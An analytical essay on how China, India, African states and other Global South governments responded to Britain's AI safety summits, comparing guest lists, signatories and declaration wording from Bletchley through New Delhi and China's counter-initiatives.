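# How China, India, African states and the wider Global South have received British AI diplomacy

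## Britain's AI summits and how to judge their reception

Since 2023 the British government has tried to bring other governments to a common position on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted a second in Seoul six months later. France and India ran the next two. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will seek the agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency.

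A global AI agreement needs support from governments outside the Western alliance. It is unclear which of them would accept one that Britain drafts, and on what terms, but the best evidence is their reception of the earlier texts. Reception here means whom a government sends, what it signs, what its officials say, and what alternatives it builds or joins.

### The sequence of summits

Bletchley dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Later hosts changed the focus, and "safety" in the summit's title gave way to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, regard this as a move away from governance and towards innovation and national AI champions. Attendance also grew, by their count from 100 at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, though Bletchley was invitation-only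 and the New Delhi event was open to the public.

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the summit series has no secretariat, no governing framework and no transparent way of choosing hosts. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only at the New Delhi summit. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host the 2027 summit and host the one in 2028, but this was still unconfirmed in April 2026.

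| When | Where | Text | Who put their names to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park (Britain) | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| May 2024 | Seoul (South Korea, with Britain) | Seoul Declaration, for leaders | 10 countries and the EU |
| May 2024 | Seoul (South Korea, with Britain) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
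| February 2025 | Paris (France) | Paris statement | Britain and the United States did not sign |
| February 2026 | New Delhi (India) | New Delhi Declaration | More than 90 countries, among them China and the United States |
| 2027 | Geneva (Switzerland) | Still to come | |
| 2027 | British G20 presidency | Manchester Compact, as proposed | |

The G20, in the last row, is a different kind of venue because it has a fixed membership and a presidency that rotates among members each year. The member holding the presidency sets the agenda and drafts the leaders' text.

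### What a declaration is, and what its drafter controls

In a summit declaration, governments state what they think and intend. The declaration creates no legal duties, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it at home.

The summit texts are cautiously worded. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times. At the top of its Seoul press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government said that 27 nations "commit to work together". The corresponding passage of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is weaker. Ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying the thresholds at which AI risks become severe, "with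 the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Hickok and colleagues note that no mechanism tracks what governments promised from one summit to the next.

Declarations still have some use, and it matters who chose their wording, because officials can build on agreed phrases at the next negotiation. Both Seoul texts open by acknowledging Bletchley.

The drafter is the government that writes the first version of a text, normally the host or the chair. A text is British-written if Britain was its drafter, whoever later amends or signs it. The Bletchley Declaration is the obvious example. Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit, so its texts are at most partly British-written.

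Whoever drafts a summit declaration has an advantage, because everyone else has to ask for changes and any sentence that nobody contests stays in. The drafter also proposes the definitions. The Bletchley Declaration defines the "frontier" by reference to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, and most of its agenda follows from that definition. Few countries build such models. The declaration also addresses governments that worry more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it, welcoming policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", but the agenda for action at the end deals with frontier risk.

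A chair can also influence the order of business. The UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists two sessions for ministers, with safety first. The ministerial statement has six paragraphs on safety, then four on innovation and three on inclusivity. A chair can even publish an account of the meeting in its own name, without needing any other government's agreement, as Britain did with the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

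The country that drafts a summit declaration cannot control whether others sign it. In 2021, Britain itself was reported to be one of seven countries, along with Germany, that had refused to sign the declaration from a climate summit hosted by South Korea. South Korea's foreign ministry replied, as Lee reported in *P4G Declaration, a Very Meaningful Achievement*, that the government had prepared the text to reflect the positions of both developed and developing countries, and that the United States and China had joined.

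### The Global South is not a bloc

The Global South is a political label, without a membership list, for the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", since most of the world's people live there. The nearest thing to an organisation is the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the United Nations, which has more than 130 members whose incomes and alliances vary widely.

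China is hard to classify as part of the Global South. Its delegation came to Bletchley "as a developing country", in a phrase that the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) carried, and its diplomats regularly present Chinese AI policy as a service to the Global South. Others dispute that a power of China's size belongs in the category. Singapore is also hard to classify, because it belongs to the G77 but is a rich city-state that works comfortably with Western countries on AI.

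Even countries whose place in the Global South is undisputed can respond differently to the same text. In September 2024 Seoul hosted a separate summit on military uses of AI, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. India and China attended but declined to sign the resulting blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). Kenya therefore helped present a document that India would not sign. Saying that the Global South as a whole supported or rejected the blueprint would be false, so it is safer to report each government's response separately.

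### Four kinds of evidence

The rank of the delegates a government sends is easy to see, but it is also easy to read too much into. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley. Eight months later its premier, Li Qiang, was due to speak at the opening of China's own AI governance meeting in Shanghai, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced at *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 2, 2024* (2024). The difference in rank suggests something about where Beijing puts its effort, but any government sends senior people to an event at home. A junior delegate also doesn't necessarily mean a lack of enthusiasm. Japan sent only a parliamentary vice-minister to the ministers' sessions in Seoul, yet it signed both Seoul texts.

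The host's invitations also determine how senior the attendees are. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, joined the Seoul leaders' session because the Korean and British leaders invited him, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit*, 2024). Leaders met by video, which is much easier for a prime minister than flying in. Official attendance lists can also be wrong or incomplete. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on Bletchley's second day, although Britain had not listed China as a participant.

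A signature on a non-binding declaration often shows only that a government was willing to be associated with the wording, because signing has almost no consequences. "Signing" is also a loose term. The Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of the countries represented, and New Zealand joined almost a year after the meeting. More than 90 countries backed the New Delhi Declaration, which suggests easy terms as much as agreement among them. A refusal is usually more informative because it involves some friction with the host, but only if the government had the chance to sign.

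Official statements can give a government's reasons, which lists of names cannot. The useful statements are specific, such as when a minister objects to a clause or names a condition. Most are courtesies, and a minister who thanks the host and praises the initiative has not agreed to anything. At Bletchley, for example, the Chinese delegation called for exchanges and cooperation on AI safety, which would be consistent with almost any later decision.

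It also matters who is speaking. Academics and campaigners often write about what the Global South wants, but their views are not those of their governments. For example, the Indian government presented its summit as a chance for "middle powers" to reshape the global AI order, while Alanoca and Okolo criticised corporate capture and the exclusion of civil society groups from the main discussions. Both accounts are informative, but only the government's is evidence of its position.

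The last kind of evidence is what a government builds or joins elsewhere. In September 2024 China and Zambia co-hosted a meeting at the United Nations on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Foreign Minister Wang Yi attended, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024). Organising such a meeting takes staff and diplomatic effort, so it is stronger evidence of a government's priorities than a signature is. It is harder to tell whether the meeting amounts to rivalry with Britain. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration the year before, and Zambia was free to work with both countries. Britain's closest partners also work through other forums, as Japan does through the G7, and this is not seen as a snub to Britain.

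### Seoul as a test of the method

The two Seoul texts came out a day apart and had very different signatories. Leaders from ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on 21 May. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) shows that the same group had met on Bletchley's second day. Singapore is the only member that could be counted as part of the Global South.

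On 22 May ministers adopted the longer statement, and seventeen more countries came in. Ten of them belong to the Global South on most definitions: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. (Türkiye is arguable. The other six are Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine.)

The two statements differ in wording as well as in signatories. Leaders pledged to "protect and promote democratic values" and cited the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the OECD and the Council of Europe as well as the UN. Ministers did not mention democratic values or the Hiroshima process. They referred to human rights, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and a Security Council resolution, and called for safety tests that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. One possible explanation is that a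 text meant for Saudi Arabia and Rwanda as well as Canada has to rest on rules that all of them already accept. The negotiating drafts would show whether anyone bargained for the changes.

China appears on neither list. Its absence from the leaders' declaration means very little, because the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

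China attended the ministers' sessions at the AI Seoul Summit but did not sign the ministerial statement. Britain's press release confirms that China took part in person and joined the day's discussions on AI safety. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists China among the governments at the sessions but not among those that adopted the statement. The news service MLex reported the same thing that day in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, in *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, says Chinese representatives signed the statement, but the official lists contradict this. Perhaps the confusion arose because the Chinese developer Zhipu AI agreed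 to a separate set of voluntary safety commitments.

Brazil and Ireland had also backed the Bletchley Declaration, and both are missing from the ministers' list of signatories. Neither is among the twenty governments in the UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). But that list also omits eight countries that did sign, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, and the British programme mentions thirty countries. Brazil may therefore have stayed away, attended but declined to sign, or not decided in time. Nobody would infer hostility from Ireland's missing signature, and on this evidence we have no better reason to infer it from Brazil's. China's case differs because two governments independently recorded its presence.

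It is less clear why China did not sign the ministers' text. Neither the British nor the Japanese government gave a reason. Yang (2024), in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily, noted that fewer countries took part than at Bletchley but did not mention that China had not signed. China may have objected to the text itself, which goes further than Bletchley's. In it, ministers recognised a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries, which a government wary of outside inspection might not accept. China might equally have objected to the forum, or to signing a companion to a declaration that others had adopted without it the day before.

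## Who was invited to Bletchley Park in 2023

Most of the governments that signed in Seoul had joined the summit process six months earlier at Bletchley Park, where Britain alone chose the guests. The guest list is therefore some evidence of which governments Britain thought it needed, but the public record covers only those that accepted, so an absent government may have been invited and declined.

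### The attendance list and the signatories

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the host. The Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of 28 countries and the EU. The totals match when Britain is added to the 27, but the lists differ on two countries. New Zealand appears only on the attendance list, and Chile only among the original signatories.

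New Zealand didn't sign because it had no representative at the summit, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). It may have sent no one because it was forming a new government at the time. Chile probably confirmed its attendance late. Its government later told the United Nations that it had taken part, and a British minister, Saqib Bhatti, explained that the list showed who had confirmed beforehand (UK Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024).

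| Region | Governments on the attendance list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine | 8 |
| East, South and South-East Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | 7 |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 4 |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 |
| North America | Canada, United States | 2 |
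| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil | 1 |
| Total | | 27 |

The list included 3 of Africa's 54 UN member states. It included 1 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, or 2 counting Chile, and neither was in Central America or the Caribbean. No Pacific island state attended. Singapore did, and the UN classes it as a small island developing state, but it is not typical of that group.

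Eleven of the 27 guest countries belong to the Global South if China and Singapore count. Twelve of the signatories do, because that list has Chile in place of New Zealand. Most of the guests, 17, were high-income countries by the World Bank's classification for that year. Four were upper-middle-income (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Türkiye), five were lower-middle-income (India, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Ukraine) and one, Rwanda, was low-income. The income figures are the same for the signatories, since Chile and New Zealand are both high-income.

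Eight of the 27 countries invited belong to the Commonwealth, an association of 56 states, most of which Britain once ruled. They are Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Rwanda and Singapore. Britain is also a member, so the other 47 members were not invited, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Pakistan and South Africa. All three African countries invited were Commonwealth members, which could reflect British diplomats' existing contacts, though three cases are too few to show a pattern.

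South Africa is the most surprising absence. In *AI Safety Summit attendees*, published shortly before the summit, the British technology site UKTN expected South Africa to attend alongside Brazil and India. After the declaration came out, the South African site TechCentral pointed out that the country had not signed it. It is unclear whether Britain invited South Africa. Of the 19 countries in the G20, only Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa were missing.

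The list also included only six of the EU's 27 members, the same six that UKTN had named as invited by early September. The European Commission attended, however, so the other 21 had some representation. The seven multilateral organisations on the list did not include the African Union or any Latin American, Caribbean or South-East Asian regional body. The closest equivalent was the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body that the British government listed under "academia and civil society".

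### Why Britain kept the meeting small

The government said in its introduction to the event, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that it wanted a focused discussion among about 100 participants. The summit would bring together a small number of countries and others "who have already done thinking in this area". Other people could contribute through four preparatory events and online question sessions. The government also said that existing international processes were the best place to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses, so the summit could concentrate on misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it.

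Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, gave the size of the venue as a further reason and spoke of "very tough decisions about invitations", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told UKTN that the limited space was a "downside of Bletchley Park" but that it had imposed discipline on attendance and agenda. Britain had chosen the venue, however, and the limit turned out to be flexible, as about 150 representatives came, according to the UK government's summary.

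When asked whether the Chinese genomics company BGI would attend, the minister Paul Scully said that officials had "actively considered national security" in choosing partners and invitees. He gave no criteria for choosing countries in his reply, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Some British politicians objected to inviting China at all.

The government did not explain its choices afterwards either. Two weeks before the summit, the technology department refused to name attendees and told reporters this was "entirely normal for summits of this nature", according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023). The list was public by 31 October, the day before the meeting. When an MP asked in November for the invitation and attendance lists, Bhatti pointed only to the published list of attendees, according to the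 UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). In January he promised a more detailed attendance list "in due course".

The only published criterion that could explain the choice of countries, "already done thinking", explains it poorly. In the week before Bletchley, 20 Latin American and Caribbean governments signed a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago, at a meeting that Chile organised with UNESCO and the region's development bank. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) lists all 20, including Argentina, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. These governments had done at least some thinking about AI, but only Brazil and Chile attended Bletchley.

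### How governments, the press and campaigners responded

Excluded governments seem to have said little about Bletchley in public. The Santiago Declaration does not appear to have been a protest, since the Santiago meeting took place before Bletchley and Brazil and Chile signed both texts. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the aim as a common regional voice on AI regulation. Britain mentioned the Santiago text approvingly, among other regional efforts, in its summary of Bletchley.

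The British government presented its guest list as broad. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) began with "leading AI nations", but six of the nine endorsing countries it named were in the Global South: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Bhatti later told the Commons, in the government's statement on the Seoul summit, that the Bletchley signatories represented most of the world's population. This is correct, but China and India alone have more than a third of the world's people, so almost any list that includes both will come close to a majority.

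Press opinion was divided, partly because writers compared the guest list with different international bodies. The list looked generous compared with earlier AI talks in the G7 and the OECD. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) called the summit "remarkable" for including low- and middle-income countries, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, welcomed "so many different countries" when speaking to Computer Weekly. But the list looked thin compared with the UN's membership, and Sustainable Investor's *Inclusivity key to minimising AI’s social harms* described the developing world's presence as "noticeably scant".

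The harshest press claim came from Uganda, where Katusiime wrote in the Kampala Independent article *Africa snubbed at global AI safety summit* that Britain had invited neither African leaders nor African technology firms. The attendance list contradicts this, since it includes three African governments and Rise Networks, apparently the Nigerian education company of that name. Katusiime would have been right about the summit's second day, when the smaller group that discussed testing new models included no African government. Uganda was among the 51 African states not on the list, and Katusiime suggested that the continent's slower progress in AI might be the reason.

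Civil society groups were the most vocal critics. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter coordinated by Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, gives its text. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with speculative risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted it to cover harms people already suffered, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan profiling and biometric surveillance, and they asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed.

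The letter did not address which countries Britain had invited, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of what the Global South thought. Its complaint was about workers and communities everywhere, including in Britain. Its organisers were British, but it had international backing. One signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed, and both were on the attendance list that appeared a day later. UKTN counted 40 industry and related organisations on that list, half of them with headquarters in the United States (*US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, 2023).

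Individual researchers such as Lehuedé, a Chilean at Cambridge, complained about which countries were represented. He wrote that "representation was never a goal underlying this summit" and thought the agenda ignored the places that supply AI's labour and materials. His examples included Kenyan data labellers paid less than two dollars an hour and a working-class district of Santiago that was fighting a Google data centre during a drought. Chile's government nevertheless signed the declaration that week.

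### The case for starting with a small group

Sumaya Nur Adan gives the best statement of the case for a small meeting in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, though she thinks it insufficient. She wrote the paper shortly before the summit for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that was also invited. She gives three reasons why rich countries like exclusive forums. First, small groups of similar governments agree faster. Second, a handful of countries host the leading developers, so agreement among them could remove much of the risk. Third, rules that begin in a small group can spread, as the OECD's minimum tax on multinational companies spread from talks in the OECD and G20 to more than 130 countries.

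Speed is the easiest of these to defend. British envoys began talking to other governments in early September 2023 and had an agreed declaration by 1 November. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their publicly backed AI safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state, was due to hold its first meeting in July 2026 and is designed to produce summaries, with no negotiated text. But a large group can also agree quickly on an undemanding text, as it did in New Delhi.

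If Britain had invited countries only for their AI capabilities, the meeting would have been much smaller. Rwanda, for example, was not invited for its frontier models. Adan responds that capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, and that one careless country is enough to create some dangers, for example by failing to stop the publication of software useful for designing biological weapons. Since then, more governments have wanted a part in making the rules. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, reports that over eighty countries are now working on AI strategies or laws, and describes the governments of India, Brazil and Indonesia as competing for influence over how other countries govern AI. Britain had invited all three, so its choice looks good on this point.

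The tax example has held up less well. The OECD's rules did spread, and the group behind them had over 145 member jurisdictions in January 2026, according to IBFD's *UN tax convention debates intensify over mutual administrative assistance*. But many of the countries that joined are dissatisfied. Fabricius (2026) explains in *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* that African and other Southern governments are negotiating a separate UN tax convention so that multinationals pay tax where they do business. Tax Justice Network complains in *UN tax convention advances toward zero draft* (2026) that governments meanwhile agreed at the OECD, behind closed doors, to exempt American multinationals. A sixth round of UN talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026, and IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* reports continuing divisions over who may tax what.

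Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says many governments felt "burned" by structures that others had designed and want AI rules made at the UN to avoid repeating the experience. He is describing a general attitude, not any one government's policy, but he was well placed to observe it. If he is right, late joiners may accept a small group's rules because they have no alternative, and then try to replace them.

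New Zealand is the only country on record as having joined the Bletchley Declaration after the summit. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including Bletchley and Seoul, and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. These included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group. The declaration's ideas have spread more widely than its membership, and Oweke credits it with creating a shared international vocabulary for frontier risk.

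Adan also argues that governments included early are more likely to stay. Her historical examples are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which rich countries negotiated among themselves. She attributes their failure to the mistrust of those left out, but France's withdrawal in 1998 did much to end the first and the European Parliament voted down the second in 2012, which weakens both examples. The summit series offers better support, since all the Southern signatories at Bletchley except Brazil and China signed again in Seoul. Yet including countries doesn't guarantee their support. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, found that only 11 African countries endorsed the New Delhi text. That is more than the three that signed at Bletchley, but only a fifth of the countries on the continent.

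The chronology weakens Adan's argument about rival coalitions. She warned that China would fill the gap if Western countries shut others out, and cited a new AI study group among the BRICS countries, then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. But that group dates from August 2023 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative from October, both before Bletchley, and China was a guest there. Rival groupings have hardened since. TechCentral reports that an American pact on AI supply chains has 24 signatories, none of them African, and that a leaked State Department draft warns 35 countries against joining both American and Chinese coalitions. But the United States and China drove this, and a longer British guest list would probably not have prevented it.

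She argues that Southern countries have expertise the leading developers lack, both from labelling data and from dealing with problems that rich countries seldom face. British policy has since moved some way towards her view. The Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town are setting up an African hub on AI safety with British and Canadian money. Britain is therefore funding safety research in South Africa, which was not represented at Bletchley.

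Adan's last argument is that people whom AI will affect should have a say in its rules, which no later event could confirm or refute. The argument also concerns more than which governments were invited, since Kenya's presence at a summit gives Kenyan data labellers a voice only if their government chooses to speak for them. The open letter made a similar point. Some people at the summit were uneasy too. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, reported from one roundtable that inclusivity was the most important issue and asked, "Whose conversation is this?", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*.

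### What the Southern signatories obtained

The word "inclusive" appears six times in the declaration, and most of the language about development is similarly general. In the text the UK government published, the signatories hope to use AI for food security, health and education and to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They note the importance of "bridging the digital divide" but promise no money, computing power or access to models. The verbs about development are also weaker than those elsewhere, as governments "welcome" help for developing countries but "resolve" to support a research network on frontier safety.

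Two other passages may have mattered more to a cautious government. The signatories accept that countries may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and repeat the phrase when discussing national policies on frontier risk. They also agree to work through "existing international fora", which include the UN. A government could therefore sign without changing its laws or giving up its preference for the UN. It isn't known who asked for these passages. Southern delegations may have won them, or British drafters may have included them from the start to make signing easy.

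The more tangible benefits lay outside the declaration. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, which was not tied to attendance. The one benefit reserved for participating countries was the promise of representation on the advisory panel for a scientific report on frontier AI, which Britain had commissioned from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain's summary listed eight "more ambitious policies" for future summits, with equity last. Participants had discussed the need to ensure that as many people as possible benefited from AI and were safe from its harms, but the summary included no proposal for doing so.

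## China's response, from Bletchley Park to the cyber dispute of 2026

China had the most advanced AI industry of the countries at Bletchley from outside the Western alliance, and its invitation was the one British politicians argued about. It signed the declaration, later held official AI talks with Britain, and then founded its own AI organisation. In November 2026 China's foreign ministry said Britain was damaging its own credibility on AI safety.

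### The British argument over the invitation

The Financial Times reported from the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that Britain had at first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". By then Britain had decided to invite China, and Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, defended the decision by saying, "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China." But the government was still "working through" what China would take part in.

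Some of the opposition came from Rishi Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him urging him to reconsider and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* quotes her as writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. The declaration contained very few commitments that a signatory could break, so Truss's objection matters more for a binding agreement than it did for Bletchley.

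The invitation fitted poorly with the rest of British policy on China. The government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and kept the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G network. Britain and its allies had also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, thought Britain might mediate, but noted that Britain was expected to stay close to American policy.

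China accepted the invitation, but two days before the summit Chatham House still thought Beijing might withdraw. On 17 October the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, which gave Beijing a reason to stay away from a meeting hosted by a close American ally.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech and the Global AI Governance Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, the day after the new chip controls. He did so in Beijing at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short statement of principles. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* called it China's most comprehensive document on international AI governance so far. (Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive attended Bletchley.)

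Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session at Bletchley, sharing the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Much of his speech came from the initiative. China pursued "a people-centred approach", he said, "on the condition of ensuring social security", according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). The official English text of the initiative, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has almost the same clause. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation also promoted the initiative by name and planned bilateral talks with other countries.

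Wu said that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", in the official translation that Reuters quoted. He wanted governments to share AI knowledge and make the technology public on open-source terms. His delegation asked for more representation for developing countries in AI governance and for help closing their gap with richer countries.

These requests would have helped China as well as poorer countries. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the line about equal rights alluded to the American chip controls. He also thought China benefited from the open release of AI models, which some people in the West were starting to reject for fear of misuse. His comments appear in Henshall and Gordon (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. Many of the governments Wu was speaking up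 for had little prospect of building a frontier model, whatever the rules on chips, but they could use one released for free.

The table compares the initiative's main demands with what the Chinese delegation reportedly said at Bletchley and with the declaration the UK government published.

| Demand in the initiative | Chinese delegation at Bletchley | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| AI should stay under human control | Yes | Largely met: it names "issues of control" as a risk and wants "appropriate human oversight" |
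| Testing and rules that depend on the level of risk | General call for stronger risk management | Met: safety testing and "risk-based policies" |
| Respect for differences between national policies | General call for mutual respect | Met |
| Help for developing countries | Yes | Partly met: welcomed, but without funding |
| More say for developing countries | Yes | General language about inclusion only |
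| Equal rights to develop and use AI | Yes | Absent |
| AI available on open-source terms | Yes | Absent |
| No exclusive groups or technological barriers | By allusion, in Drexel's reading | Absent |
| UN talks on an international institution for AI | A mechanism "with universal participation" | Absent: it relies on "existing international fora" and further summits |
| Caution over military AI | Not in the published accounts | Absent |

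The declaration therefore met China's demands on safety and national discretion, but not those that would have required Western governments to give something up. A promise of equal rights to develop AI would have been hard to reconcile with the American chip controls. Western governments disagreed with one another about open source. Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023) reported that France had fought hard for open source, and that its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had argued against discarding it "upfront".

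China probably can't take credit for the demands that the declaration did meet. Britain had called the summit to discuss control of AI, and many other governments wanted freedom to set their own rules.

China signed the declaration without getting most of what Wu had asked for. The text refers to human rights but not to democratic values, and it doesn't defend export controls or criticise open release, so signing it committed China to nothing that its own initiative opposed. This suggests that China will sign a non-binding text that doesn't contradict its positions, even if the text doesn't adopt them.

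The state-run China Daily (2023) made the two documents sound closer than they were when it described the equal right to develop and use AI as similar in spirit to the declaration's hope that AI would be used "for good and for all". A country can benefit from AI without having any right to the chips needed to build it. China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, also made the case for the initiative in The Times on 11 November, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023).

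### The second day at Bletchley

On the summit's second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting, where participants agreed on testing new AI models. Britain did not list China among them. Dowden had said on television the day before that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join".

The record does not clearly support the common claim that Britain shut China out that day. China's science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting, but The Japan Times reported that he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and that Britain would not say why China was not on the list. Horsfall writes that Chinese officials attended on both days but that Britain did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks. Most likely, Wu took part in some of the second day's business and Britain kept him out of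 the public part.

Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, a reprint of a Reuters report, gives several possible reasons. Britain may have wanted to present a united front, and China had not backed the agreement on testing. Protocol may also have mattered, since Wu was junior to the other participants.

It is unclear whether China refused the testing agreement or never had the chance to join. The science ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to it. If Britain had already decided that the agreement was for like-minded countries, China's absence shows more about British policy than Chinese. The fact that China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul is better evidence of Chinese policy, because Chinese officials were present and the statement favoured external evaluations.

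China's initiative proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, so China does not seem to object to testing itself. It more likely objects to foreign governments, or bodies close to them, doing the testing, though this is only an inference from two missing signatures.

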